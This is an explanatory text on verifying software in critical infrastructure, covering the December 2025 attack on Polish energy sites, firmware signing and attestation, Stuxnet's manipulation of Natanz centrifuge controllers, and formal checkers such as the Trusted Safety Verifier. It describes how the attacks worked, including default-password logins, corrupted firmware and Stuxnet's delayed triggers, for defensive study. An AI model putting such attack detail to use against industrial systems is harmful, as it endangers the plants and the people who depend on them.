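Provers are large programs, and finding a proof can take hours. Checking a finished proof is much simpler, because each step only has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Some provers write out the whole proof so that a small, separate program can check it. Even if the prover is badly written or sabotaged, a sound checker will reject an invalid proof because some step will break a rule.

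A proof checker can be small enough for one person to read. The core of HOL Light, a proof assistant used by mathematicians and hardware engineers, is only a few hundred lines long, and every theorem has to pass through it. Wheeler used a separate program, ivy, to recheck the formal proof of diverse double-compiling. Different people can also write several checkers in different languages, compile them with different compilers and run them on computers that have never shared a network. An attacker would then have to corrupt every checker to get a false proof accepted.

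Even then, the checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement it was given. If someone has weakened the statement to require that altitude hold work correctly only during its first 4,000 hours, even a flawless checker will accept a valid proof of it. An engineer has to read the statement on a screen that displays it accurately and confirm that the binary it describes is the one going into the aircraft. The computers must also execute instructions as their manuals describe. Thompson warned that malicious code in a processor's microcode, the built-in layer that carries out its instructions, would be almost impossible to detect.

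## The December 2025 attack on Polish energy sites: altered controller firmware

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers disabled equipment at more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. Most of the farms used Hitachi controllers, and the attackers replaced the controllers' firmware (the software stored inside them) with a corrupted copy. The alteration was crude compared with fast16, which shifted a simulation's results by a few per cent. The corrupted firmware crashed as soon as it started. The controllers installed it because they did not compare it with the manufacturer's original, and any such comparison would have exposed the change.

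### What stopped and what kept running

A wind or solar farm delivers its electricity to the grid through a substation, which usually has no staff. A controller called a remote terminal unit (RTU) reports the substation's condition to the distribution grid operator and carries out the operator's commands. The January 2026 *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, describes how the attackers reached these units. Each site had a combined firewall and remote-access gateway whose login was open to the internet and required only a password. The attackers gained administrator rights on the gateways. Nobody knows exactly how, because they later reset the gateways and investigators could not recover complete logs.

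The attackers could open the RTU's web page from the gateway. They logged in with a built-in account called "Default", which still had its factory password and had permission to replace the firmware. They uploaded a version of Hitachi's firmware with 240 meaningless bytes inserted where the program starts. The processor restarted every time it reached an invalid instruction there, which trapped it in an endless loop.

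The attackers damaged the other equipment without writing new firmware to it:

| Equipment | What the attackers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hitachi RTUs | Uploaded corrupted firmware | Endless restarts |
| RTUs made by the Polish company Mikronika | Logged in with default passwords and gave a command to delete all files | Device failure |
| Hitachi protection relays, which isolate electrical faults (two cases) | Deleted essential files | Shut down and would not restart |
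| Operators' display computers (some sites) | Ran malware that destroys files | Loss of data |
| Moxa converters for serial cables | Reset them, then changed the password and network address | Unreachable |

The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska concluded that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too, but that losing all 30 sites at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid. SecurityWeek's *Default ICS Credentials Exploited in Destructive Attack on Polish Energy Facilities* reports that the security company Dragos found that operators eventually recovered the RTUs, although some other control devices were beyond repair.

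At least part of the attack was automated. It worked through the network addresses at each site in ascending order, and when it failed against one device, it did not try the later addresses in that part of the network. A single well-protected device could therefore have kept the attack from reaching the devices after it.

Security companies first suspected Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, of the attack, but CERT Polska matched the attackers' servers to a different group. In July 2026 the EU and the UK attributed the attack to the 16th Centre of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), as The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* reports. The Kremlin denies carrying out such operations.

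### A second heat and power plant

The January report also covered a large heat and power plant, where security software stopped the attackers' file-destroying malware. In August, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* revealed an attack on a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Its steam turbine and water treatment system stopped at around 7 a.m. on 29 December. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so staff first assumed the contractors had made a mistake. Staff reported the stoppage only for information, and CERT Polska investigated because it already knew about the attacks on wind farms.

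The attackers had reached the heat plant through one of those farms. A mobile router there was on a private mobile network that the grid company used to communicate with its equipment. The network's settings allowed any connected device to contact any other, and the attackers found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password. Through it they reached three Siemens controllers, which they apparently switched to "stop" and locked with a password. The operators restored service quickly enough that customers did not lose heat or electricity.

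CERT Polska reports no altered firmware at this plant. Stopping is a normal function of an industrial controller, so a controller running the approved software will stop when someone with access sends the command. Checking the firmware against the approved version would have found nothing wrong, even as the turbine was stopping.

The operators reset the Siemens controllers and reloaded the control programs from backups to get the plant running again. This shortened the outage, but it erased the controllers' logs and replaced whatever programs the attackers had left there. The attackers had connected to the same three controllers on Christmas Day, for reasons that investigators could not establish. If the staff had copied the programs before the reset and compared their hashes with those of the backups, they would at least have known whether anyone had changed the programs.

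### The protection that nobody had switched on

Hitachi introduced secure update in version 13.2.1 to guard against unauthorised firmware. It makes the RTU check a digital signature before accepting a new file. The owner has to switch the feature on, and it was off on every affected unit that supported it.

Many of the units may not have supported the feature. Of the four firmware versions that CERT Polska lists at the affected farms, only 13.5.2.0 is recent enough to include it. The other three range from 12.6.6.0 to 13.1.1.0, so owners would have had to upgrade those units first.

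CERT Polska adds that secure update might not have helped even where it was available, because a flaw known since April 2024 allowed users to bypass it. That now looks too pessimistic, because Hitachi Energy narrowed its description of the flaw (*CVE-2024-2617* in NIST's US vulnerability database) in March 2026. An RTU can contain several communication units, each with its own firmware, and Hitachi Energy now says that the bypass works unless secure update is enabled on every one. On that description, a farm running 13.5.2.0 would have been safe from this bypass if its owner had enabled the feature on all units.

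The bypass also requires a logged-in user with sufficient rights, but the default account presumably met that condition. Sources differ on which version fixes the problem. *Hitachi Energy RTU500 Series Product*, a January 2025 notice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, repeats Hitachi's advice to install 13.6.1 and enable secure update on every unit, whereas CERT Polska gives 13.7.7 as the corrected version. Owners have good reason to install the later one.

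According to SecurityWeek, Hitachi blamed poor "cyber-hygiene" at the sites, citing default passwords, outdated firmware and disabled security features. The criticism is fair, but a protection that is off by default will stay off at many unstaffed substations. Cybersecurity Dive reported that, after the attack, CISA urged operators to enable firmware verification and to make suppliers enforce password changes.

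### From a hash to a signature

The simplest way to recognise the altered file is to compare its hash with that of the approved file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. An RTU that already holds the approved hash can therefore refuse the altered file.

But the RTU cannot hold the hash of a version that Hitachi has not yet written. If the hash arrives with the new file, an attacker can replace both. A digital signature solves this. The manufacturer keeps a private key secret and builds the matching public key into every device. It uses the private key to turn the hash of each new version into a signature, which anyone with the public key can check.

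RSA, one common method, can be shown with small numbers. Let the public key be the pair (3233, 17) and the private key 2753. If the hash of the firmware is 2790, the manufacturer computes the signature, and the device checks it, as follows:

`signature = 2790^2753 mod 3233 = 65`

`check: 65^17 mod 3233 = 2790`

Here "mod 3233" means the remainder after dividing by 3233. The result matches the hash the device computed from the file, so the device accepts the file. If someone alters the file and its hash becomes 2791, the old signature still gives 2790 and the device rejects the file. To sign the altered file, the attacker needs a number whose 17th power leaves a remainder of 2791 when divided by 3233. With numbers this small, a computer could find it at once by trying them all. Real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, for which no known method is fast enough on today's computers.

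### Secure boot and old versions

Secure update applies this check only when a file arrives, so it does not stop an intruder who writes to the device's storage by another route, as the attackers did when they deleted files from the Mikronika units. Secure boot repeats the check every time the device starts. A small program in read-only memory verifies the signature on the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. The bootloader then verifies the operating system, which verifies the control application. If a check fails, the device does not run that stage.

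That refusal may be enough for an attacker who only wants to disable the device. If an RTU had secure boot but accepted any upload, the 240 bytes would have invalidated the signature, and the RTU would have refused to start instead of restarting endlessly. The grid company would still have lost contact with it. To stay in service, the RTU must either reject the file before overwriting the old one or keep a second, working copy to fall back on. Semiconductor Engineering's *Learnings From The Polish Energy Sector Attacks*, a commentary that promotes the services of the test-equipment company Keysight, argues that hardware designers should examine every state from which a device cannot recover, because a saboteur can put it there on purpose.

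A signature check doesn't stop an attacker from reinstalling an old version, because the old signature remains valid. If an owner upgrades from 13.5.2 to 13.7.7 to remove the bypass, an attacker with access to the upload page could reinstall the genuine 13.5.2 and then exploit the flaw. To prevent this, the device stores the lowest version it will accept in a counter that can only go up. The manufacturer has to include the version number in the signed data, or an attacker could relabel an old file. In Poland the corrupted firmware was labeled 13.5.3.0, newer than anything installed at the farms, so a version check without a signature check would have accepted it.

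A device that raises the counter too early cannot return to the old version if the new one turns out to be faulty. A carefully designed device therefore raises the counter only after the new version has run properly for a while.

### Measured boot and remote attestation

With secure boot, the device checks its own software, and the grid company does not learn the result. Measured boot produces evidence that someone else can check. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) describes the procedure for network equipment such as routers. The procedure relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds a private signing key and a set of protected registers.

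At start-up, each stage hashes the next one before launching it. It writes the hash, known as a measurement, in an ordinary log and also sends it to the TPM. Software cannot set a TPM register to a value of its choice. It can only "extend" the register, which means combining the existing value with a new measurement:

`new register value = hash(old register value, measurement)`

The final value therefore depends on every measurement and their order. If the software at the third stage has been altered, the second stage records its hash before it starts, and the altered software cannot remove that record.

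Remote attestation delivers this evidence to a verifier, a separate computer that knows what the measurements should be. For a small example, let three-digit numbers stand in for the measurements and let simple arithmetic replace the hash:

`new value = (31 × old value + measurement) mod 1009`

The register starts at 0. The bootloader's measurement is 412, so the register becomes 412. The operating system's is 87, which gives 751, and the control application's is 650, which gives 724. Some time later, the grid company wants to know what the RTU loaded:

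1. The verifier picks a random number that it has never used before, 58213, and sends it to the RTU with a request for the register's value.
2. The TPM signs 58213 and 724 together. The RTU returns them with the signature and the log, which lists 412, 87 and 650.
3. The verifier checks the signature with that RTU's public key, which shows that the answer came from the right device.
4. It confirms that the answer contains 58213.
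5. It repeats the arithmetic on the log and gets 724, so the log agrees with the register.
6. It compares 412, 87 and 650 with the manufacturer's signed list of approved measurements, and finds all three.

IETF's *YANG-CHARRA for TPMs* (2022), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, defines a request of this kind, with fields for the fresh number (called a nonce) and the registers to report. Each step blocks a different way of cheating. Suppose someone has replaced the control application with one whose measurement is 231, so that the register ends at 305:

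| What the attacker tries | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| Sends the true log | 231 is not on the approved list |
| Changes 231 to 650 in the log | The log gives 724, but the signed register value is 305 |
| Sends a genuine answer recorded yesterday | The answer contains yesterday's random number |
| Gets the answer from a clean RTU of the same model | The signature belongs to a different device |

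In this toy version, the attacker could also compute one more measurement that would bring the register from 305 back to 724, but a real hash makes that infeasible.

Attestation does not itself stop the altered software, so someone has to act on the result. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of a power grid where equipment that could do physical harm would accept commands only from devices that had passed attestation.

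Attestation would have added little against the firmware used in Poland. An RTU that crashes at its first instruction cannot respond to a verifier, and the grid companies already knew that they had lost contact with the RTUs. Attestation is more useful against firmware that keeps working. With the same access, a more patient attacker might have installed a version that sent the grid company false readings, and the first sign of it could have been an unrecognized firmware measurement during attestation.

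### What a valid signature can hide

All of these checks confirm that the signer approved the software, so anyone who steals the signing key can approve any software. The manufacturer then has to issue a new key and make every device reject the old one, which is slow for equipment in unstaffed substations. Some of the Polish RTUs still ran firmware from before secure update existed, so a key cancellation might not have reached them for years.

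A dishonest manufacturer doesn't need to steal a signing key, because it has its own. Volkswagen's engine computers would all have passed attestation, since they were running the software Volkswagen had installed. An honest manufacturer can also sign sabotaged code without knowing it, as SolarWinds did when it shipped a backdoored product in properly signed updates.

The checking code can have flaws too, as Hitachi's did. According to the revised description, that flaw depended on secure update being off in one part of a device that had it on elsewhere. Proving the signature arithmetic correct would not have revealed it, because the error lay in when the device applied the check. The first program in the chain is especially sensitive, since nothing earlier measures it. If someone alters that program, it can send the TPM the approved measurements regardless of what the device loads.

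Finally, a measurement records a program only as it was when it was loaded. Fedorkow and colleagues cover programs that start after the operating system is running, but leave continuous checking of code in memory to other work. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a running program can change its instructions without changing the stored file. The TPM will then keep signing the old measurements until the device restarts, which may take months for a substation controller. Fast16 also changed instructions in memory while leaving the stored file intact. A runtime monitor may still detect such a change if the software starts to misbehave.

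The intruders did not need to change any program to attack the smaller heat plant. They logged in to a controller with its default password and most likely turned on the manufacturer's built-in remote-access service. Attestation that covered only the software would probably have passed that controller while it carried the attackers' traffic to the turbine.

### Rules for aircraft and road vehicles

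Aircraft and cars also receive new software long after they leave the factory. Maintainers can install field-loadable software without removing the computer from the aircraft, and many cars download updates at home. Regulators in both industries require protection for this process but mostly let the manufacturer choose the method.

| Document | What it requires for updates | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
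| DO-178C, on field-loadable software | Detection of corrupted, incomplete or incompatible loads, and safeguards against starting a load by accident | Accepted guidance for airliner software |
| Airliner security rules | Protection against unauthorised changes, by a method the applicant chooses | Permanent rule in the EU; case-by-case conditions in the US |
| UN Regulation 155 | A certified system for managing cyber risks, including manipulated updates and stolen signing keys | Binding in the EU for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for nearly all new cars, vans, lorries and buses since July 2024 |
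| UN Regulation 156 | A certified system for managing updates, with protection of their authenticity and integrity | Same EU dates as Regulation 155 |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | A risk-based engineering process covering the vehicle's whole life, including updates | Voluntary standard, published in 2021 |

DO-178C's loading requirements address accidental corruption, so a checksum that reliably detects a damaged file satisfies them. Regulators address deliberate changes through security conditions attached to certification. These conditions do not specifically require digital signatures, but Boeing signs its 787 software, and the industry document ARINC 835 explains how to sign loadable aircraft software.

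Where a file's signature is checked matters as much as the signature itself. If an airline's server verifies a file and then copies it to a maintenance laptop, someone could alter it there, and the change could go unnoticed unless the aircraft checks the file again. DO-355 therefore gives airlines guidance on handling software and the equipment that loads it. Since February 2026, EU rules known as Part-IS have also required airlines and maintenance companies to manage their information-security risks.

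Under the UN regulations, an authority must approve a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it, a process called type approval. Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to consider a list of threats, including software manipulated before the update begins. A signature applied after the manipulation would not reveal it. ISO/SAE 21434 offers a recognised way to carry out and document this analysis, but following it does not replace approval. The United States applies neither UN regulation.

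Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to protect the vehicle software's version or identification number against unauthorised changes and to let inspectors read it through a standard connection. For updates sent over the air, the vehicle must have enough power to finish the installation. If the update fails, the vehicle must either return to the previous version or enter a safe state. An RTU built to return to its previous version could have recovered from the corrupted firmware by itself, although the attackers could have tried again.

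Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must also assess whether it affects any system that the authority has approved, such as the brakes or emission controls, and seek a new or extended approval if it does. This gives the authority a record of changes that regulators lacked when Volkswagen was recalibrating its engines. But the manufacturer makes the assessment, and a company hiding a defeat device could describe the update as a change to engine noise.

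## Stuxnet and the Trusted Safety Verifier: checking changed control logic before it runs

An industrial controller runs two layers of software. The manufacturer supplies the firmware, as Hitachi did for the Polish substations, and the plant's engineers write the control logic, which decides when a particular pump starts or valve closes. The engineers revise the control logic whenever the plant changes, so the manufacturer cannot sign every legitimate version in advance. The engineers could sign it themselves, but an intruder on the computer they use to write and load it could probably get altered logic signed too.

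Stuxnet, malware that a Belarusian antivirus company discovered in 2010, ran on computers used to program industrial controllers. It altered the control logic at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and hid the change from anyone who looked at a screen. In 2014, a research team presented the Trusted Safety Verifier (TSV), a small device that examines new programs on their way to a controller and blocks any that could break a safety rule.

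### Two attacks on the centrifuges

Natanz enriched uranium in gas centrifuges, whose rotors normally spin 63,000 times a minute. The plant arranged the centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades, and ran them with programmable logic controllers (PLCs) made by Siemens. Each pass through a PLC's control cycle, called a scan, typically lasts several milliseconds.

Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, describes two versions of Stuxnet that attacked different equipment. The earlier one, which someone uploaded to VirusTotal in 2007, closed valves so that gas pressure rose inside the centrifuges. The later one, from 2009, changed the rotors' speed. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, judge that the rise in pressure would have caused serious damage. Langner thinks the attackers took care to avoid sudden destruction and wanted the rotors to wear out early.

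Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), of Symantec, took the later version apart in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*. It infected Windows computers that ran Step 7, the Siemens software for programming PLCs. Step 7 exchanges code with a PLC through a library file of 109 functions. Stuxnet substituted its own file, which passed 93 of the functions on to the original and intercepted the other 16, including those that read and write code. It then added its own blocks of code to the PLC, with a call to them at the start of the main program so that they ran first in every scan. From there the attack went as follows:

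1. The added code counted speed readings that fell within the expected range of 807 to 1,210 hertz (turns per second), up to 60 a minute. The counter started at 1,187,136 and had to reach 2,299,104, which takes almost 13 days.
2. It waited two more hours.
3. It suspended the plant's own control logic and raised the speed to 1,410 hertz, about a third above normal. After 15 minutes it let the plant's logic resume.
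4. It counted again, this time for about 27 days, then slowed the rotors to 2 hertz and sped them up to 1,064, which took 50 minutes.

After that, the two kinds of attack alternated. Slowing a rotor can break it because it has to pass through speeds at which it vibrates strongly.

### What engineers and operators saw

An engineer who used an infected computer to inspect the PLC's main program saw a clean copy, because Stuxnet removed its additions from the code before the computer displayed it. If the engineer loaded a new version, Stuxnet infected that too. An identity check on the same computer would have hashed the clean copy and reported a match.

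Stuxnet played recorded normal readings back to the operators only during its valve attack, when it repeated 21 seconds of sensor values. Many accounts say it also did this during the speed attack, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about the malware. The speed attack needed no recording. Any display of rotor speed would have read from the PLC's memory, which the plant's own logic updated. While Stuxnet had that logic suspended, the last normal values stayed in memory. Because rotor speed hardly varies in normal operation, an unchanging figure looked right.

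Testing would have been little help against Stuxnet. It infected a PLC only if the PLC's configuration listed at least 33 frequency converters (the power supplies that set motor speed) of two particular makes, so it would not have infected a small test bench. Even on a PLC that met this condition, a test would have had to run at normal speed for almost two weeks before anything happened.

The attack was still noticeable. Langner notes that anyone in the hall without ear protection could have heard 164 centrifuges slow almost to a stop and speed up again, and that the engineering software's diagnostics could have revealed that the control logic had stopped for up to an hour. But someone would have needed a reason to look, and staff were used to breakages. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, cites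 officials close to the UN's nuclear inspectors who put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year.

The institute also reports that a major problem directly affected at least 11 cascades in one part of the plant between November 2009 and late January 2010. Eleven cascades of 164 centrifuges contain about 1,800 machines, though not all of them necessarily broke. Langner cautions that nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the trouble at Natanz could in theory have had another cause.

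### A checkpoint on the cable

TSV checks the behaviour of control code without relying on the engineers' computer. McLaughlin, Zonouz and colleagues built it on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and placed it on the cable between the plant's network and the PLC (*A Trusted Safety Verifier for Process Controller Code*, 2014). It intercepts all code bound for the PLC and checks it against rules written by the plant's engineers. The PLC keeps running its previous program during the check. Stuxnet's trick of displaying clean copies would not have worked on TSV, because TSV examines the code actually being sent to the PLC.

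The design limits the trusted computing base to the PLC and the Raspberry Pi. Someone has to be physically present to change the safety rules, for example by plugging in a USB stick. If a program fails the check, the device can sound a hard-wired alarm, because malware on an operator's computer could suppress an on-screen message. A physical switch lets staff bypass the check in an emergency.

An insider on the plant floor can also use that switch to bypass the check, and McLaughlin and colleagues state that TSV does not protect against this. It also does not protect against forged sensor readings or altered PLC firmware, which can skip the verified program.

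### From controller code to a graph

TSV first translates the PLC program into an intermediate language, ILIL, because PLC instructions have hidden effects that make the code hard to analyse. For instance, the Siemens instruction `A I 0.5` (nominally "and input bit 5") combines that bit with the previous result only if a certain status flag is set, and otherwise loads the bit. It then sets the flag, which affects the next instruction. In ILIL, every such effect is a separate, explicit step. Because TSV starts from low-level code, it can also handle programs that engineers drew in a graphical language such as ladder logic, which resembles a circuit diagram.

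Next, TSV uses symbolic execution to work out everything the program could do in one scan. McLaughlin and colleagues give a small example:

`if input > 10 then input := input / 2`

`output := input + 6`

Suppose the rule is that the output must never exceed 12. If the input can be any number, four cases cover all of them:

| Input | Output | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or less | input + 6 | Holds |
| Above 6, up to 10 | input + 6 | Broken |
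| Above 10, up to 12 | input / 2 + 6 | Holds |
| Above 12 | input / 2 + 6 | Broken |

A model checker that treated each value of a 32-bit input separately would have to check 4.3 billion cases. TSV applies the rule only to the values at the end of the scan, because no output reaches the machinery before then. It therefore accepts a program that sets a forbidden value and corrects it within the same scan.

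A PLC remembers values from one scan to the next, so TSV has to check sequences of scans. It builds a graph in which each point is a possible state of the PLC's memory and each arrow is one scan. Each point also records which of the conditions mentioned in the rules are true there. If a scan leads to memory values that are already in the graph, TSV draws the arrow to the existing point. A standard model checker, NuSMV, then searches the graph for a path that breaks a rule. The rules are written in temporal logic, so they can cover the order of events as well as forbidden combinations.

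### A valve and a pump

Suppose a pump adds a treatment chemical to a tank of water, and a valve releases the treated water to customers. The two must never be on together, because the chemical would flow straight out. The PLC has two inputs, "dose" and "release", and its program is:

`valve := release`

`pump := dose and not release`

The rule is `always not (pump and valve)`, and this program can't break it. A saboteur now adds a counter, n, which starts at zero and disables the protection once the valve has been open for three scans in a row:

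`if release then n := n + 1, up to a maximum of 3; otherwise n := 0`

`valve := release`

`pump := dose and (not release or n = 3)`

Symbolic execution of one scan gives three cases:

| At the start of the scan | New n | Valve | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release off | 0 | Off | On if dose is on |
| Release on, n is 0 or 1 | n + 1 | On | Off |
| Release on, n is 2 or 3 | 3 | On | On if dose is on |

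The last case can break the rule, but only if the program can reach it. TSV starts with n at zero and follows the arrows. There are 64 possible sequences of inputs over three scans, but they lead to only six different states, and one of those has the pump and the valve both on. The path to it is the counterexample:

| Scan | Release | Dose | n | Valve | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | Off | 1 | On | Off |
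| 2 | On | Off | 2 | On | Off |
| 3 | On | On | 3 | On | **On** |

TSV blocks the program and gives the operator this sequence. It can also run the program on these inputs and test the rule after every instruction. The test first fails after the line that sets the pump, which is where the saboteur made the change.

The saboteur might instead set one of the PLC's built-in timers to an hour. TSV would still find the violation within a few scans, because its model allows a timer to finish at any moment, however long the real delay is.

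Suppose the saboteur leaves out the counter and changes the second line of the original program to `pump := false`. The valve still opens on request, and customers receive untreated water. The pump never runs while the valve is open, so TSV accepts the program. The engineers could catch this version by adding a rule that the pump must run whenever "dose" is on and "release" is off.

Attackers can look for such gaps systematically. The survey *Attacks on Industrial Control Logic and Formal Verification-Based Defenses* (Sun, Mera and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2011 attack on a program that prevents conflicting train movements. Engineers sometimes protect a variable indirectly, with a rule about two other variables that normally determine its value. The attack changes the protected variable directly and leaves the other two alone, so the rule still holds.

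### Six programs and fourteen scans

McLaughlin and colleagues tried TSV on six control programs:

| Program | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Traffic lights | Crossing directions never have green together |
| Assembly line | No arm comes down until the belt has stopped |
| Stacker | The machine never pushes a product out while the melter is working |
| Package sorter | No more than one arm extends at a time |
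| Railway interlocking | No two trains ever have conflicting routes |
| PID controller, the most common kind for quantities such as temperature | The controlled quantity never exceeds a fixed limit |

The researchers planted a fault in the traffic-light program that turned both directions green after one correct cycle. The Trusted Safety Verifier (TSV) found the fault, produced the timer values that triggered it and identified the instruction that switched on the second green light. This shows that the whole procedure works, but only on one short attack that the researchers wrote themselves.

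Most of the checking time goes into building the graph, and it depends heavily on depth, the number of successive scans that TSV explores. For the traffic lights, the times were:

| Depth | Desktop computer | Raspberry Pi |
|---|---|---|
| 10 scans | Under 10 seconds | 1 minute |
| 14 scans | 2 minutes | 17 minutes |

Searching the finished graph took at most another 10 seconds on the desktop and 90 on the Raspberry Pi. A delay of a few minutes is acceptable for a program that engineers load once and run for months. But each extra scan roughly doubled the time on the Raspberry Pi, and at that rate a depth of 30 scans would take about two years.

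A saboteur who knows that TSV searches to a depth of 14 can use a counter to delay the attack until step 15. McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that 14 is well above the three different outputs that Stuxnet used to manipulate the centrifuges. That comparison overstates TSV's ability to catch Stuxnet, which also counted for 13 days before producing the first of those outputs. Its counter went up by at most 60 at a time, so it needed at least 18,533 steps. TSV allows a timer to finish early but follows a counter step by step, so, based on its published description, it would have stopped searching long before the attack began. The researchers could not test this because they were still trying to obtain Stuxnet's disassembled PLC code when they wrote the paper.

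They suggest that a plant could reject any program able to produce more than 14 outputs in a row without repeating one. A program that counts in memory while its outputs stay the same would pass this check. If the plant applied the same limit to memory, it would have to reject every program that totals running hours or finished bottles.

Stuxnet also set the speeds by sending network messages to the frequency converters. A rule that limited only the PLC's ordinary outputs would not have covered those messages, even if the search had gone deep enough.

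### VetPLC and the problem of timing

TSV assumes that a timer can finish at any moment, which makes triggers harder to hide but also leads it to consider impossible cases. If a program starts a 5-second timer and a 10-second timer together, TSV considers the case in which the 10-second timer finishes first, and it may block a harmless program. In *Towards Automated Safety Vetting of PLC Code in Real-World Plants* (2019), Zhang, Chen and colleagues criticise static checks of PLC programs for such false alarms, and earlier work, including TSV, for examining PLCs in isolation. In a factory, a PLC exchanges signals with robots, machine tools and other PLCs, and a fault may appear only if the signals arrive at particular times.

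One example comes from an assembly line for model cars. A robot places a finished part on a pallet and sends a "delivered" signal that lasts half a second. While the robot works, the PLC updates the part's radio tag, which takes 15 to 20 seconds. The PLC releases the pallet only if the update is complete while the signal is on. The robot normally takes about 24.5 seconds, so the update has finished by then. If someone speeds the robot up to 10 seconds, its signal ends before the update does and the pallet never leaves. More pallets arrive behind it until the conveyor overflows, even though the robot's program and the PLC's program each look reasonable on their own.

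Their tool, VetPLC, first analyses the programs of all the connected machines to work out which signals must come before which. It then learns the timing from recordings of the real equipment. For this part of the assembly line, the researchers recorded 35 variables over 20 runs and found that the robot took between 24.4 and 24.6 seconds. It was moving at an average of 400 millimetres per second, but it could go as fast as 3,300, and a safety standard recommends 250 for critical operations. They used those speeds to widen the range:

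`shortest time = 24.4 × 400 / 3,300 ≈ 3 seconds`

`longest time = 24.6 × 400 / 250 ≈ 39.4 seconds`

Finally, VetPLC divides each range into slices, generates sequences of signals with a time for each, and runs the PLC program on them in a simulator. A runtime monitor checks rules such as "the pallet must be free to leave within 30 seconds of arriving". The temporal logic in TSV can express the order of events but not a deadline in seconds.

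Zhang and colleagues tested ten scenarios, five on the assembly line and five on a model factory with several PLCs. They found violations only when they varied the timing of the signals as well as their order. In one scenario, a robot could get stuck outside its safe zone. VetPLC's analysis cut the possible signal orders for that scenario from 13,700 to 446, but adding timing, with each time range divided into five slices, raised the number of sequences to 8,846. Each run took about 55 seconds, so trying them all one after another would take more than five days. That may be fine when a factory is commissioning a production line, but it is far too slow for a device that holds every new program until it has been checked.

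These results are good evidence that timing matters, but weaker evidence about sabotage, because all the faults were developers' own mistakes and the researchers did not run TSV on the same scenarios. The researchers argue that VetPLC would find planted faults in the same way, and that the range of conditions that trigger a fault could suggest whether it was deliberate. The stuck-robot fault occurred at any speed from 250 to 959 millimetres per second, whereas a saboteur would probably choose a much narrower condition.

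An attacker who can forge a signal can go outside VetPLC's timing ranges, just as they could produce the sensor jumps that the ground spoiler analysis excluded as unrealistic. If someone tampers with the plant before the recordings are made, VetPLC will also learn the altered timing as normal.

### Attacks that a check before loading would miss

Sun and colleagues reviewed about thirty years of research on attacks and formal defences for PLC programs. Several of the attacks they describe hide from engineers much as Stuxnet did, but TSV's position on the cable helps against only some of them:

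| Attack | What it does | Could a check before loading catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder logic bomb | Hides a subroutine with ordinary-looking names, which replaces sensor readings when triggered | Yes, if the effect breaks a stated rule within the search depth |
| CLIK | Changes the control logic and sends engineers simulated traffic from an unaltered PLC | Yes, on the same condition |
| CaFDI | Leaves the program alone and feeds it forged sensor values chosen to cause harm | No |
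| HARVEY | Alters the PLC's firmware, so that operators see the commands they expect while the machinery receives others | No |

Signed firmware is a better defence against the last of these. The survey describes another possibility, a system that checks the running program inside the PLC during every scan, using a separate layer of software beneath the control program.

Formal verification of PLC programs is already used in industry, for example at the Darlington nuclear power station in Canada. However, the survey found that most research studies relied on hand-written rules and a few simple programs, and that there was no shared set of realistic programs for comparing tools. Few studies included a model of the physical plant, and a tool without one cannot determine which sensor readings are possible. Most of the open-source tools were no longer supported. The main exception was PLCverif,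 a tool for Siemens programs.

### Newer tools and language models

Tool development has since picked up. In 2025, the physics laboratories CERN and GSI published a case study on offering PLC verification as a service for a safety-critical system. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) applies solver-based model checking to ladder logic, and *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) supports several PLC languages in one framework, which its developers present as the successor to PLCverif. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) uses the framework to look for hidden sabotage code of the kind in the table above and to work out the condition that triggers it. An investigator can use that condition to reproduce the attack safely and to judge whether an innocent programmer could have written it.

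Language models now write PLC programs too, so there is more new logic to check. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent whose programs must pass verification before the system accepts them. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) tests programs from language models one scan at a time, because a program can compile without errors and still control the plant wrongly.

Models can also help write the rules, which are usually the scarcer resource. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) is an experimental study of this use. An engineer might give a model the sentence "the pump must not run while the valve is open" and get back a formula for the verifier. The engineer still has to read the formula, since a misplaced "not" would make the verifier enforce the wrong rule. If the model derives the rules from a running program that someone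 has already tampered with, the sabotage will count as normal behaviour under those rules.

*Trace2ST* (2026) uses a language model and a verifier to reconstruct a PLC's program from recordings of its inputs and outputs. In principle, an engineer could record these signals at the PLC's wiring and compare the reconstructed program with the approved one, without trusting the computer that loaded the PLC. The comparison would reveal only changes that had already affected the outputs. For example, a recording from the 13 days when Stuxnet was counting would have shown a PLC working normally.

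## The Unmanned Little Bird: a helicopter built to withstand hostile code

In 2012, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). Its engineers set out to build aircraft that would stay safe with hostile code already running on board, whereas signed firmware and the Trusted Safety Verifier are meant to keep altered code out of a controller. DARPA also hired professional attackers, known as the Red Team, to try to break into what the engineers built.

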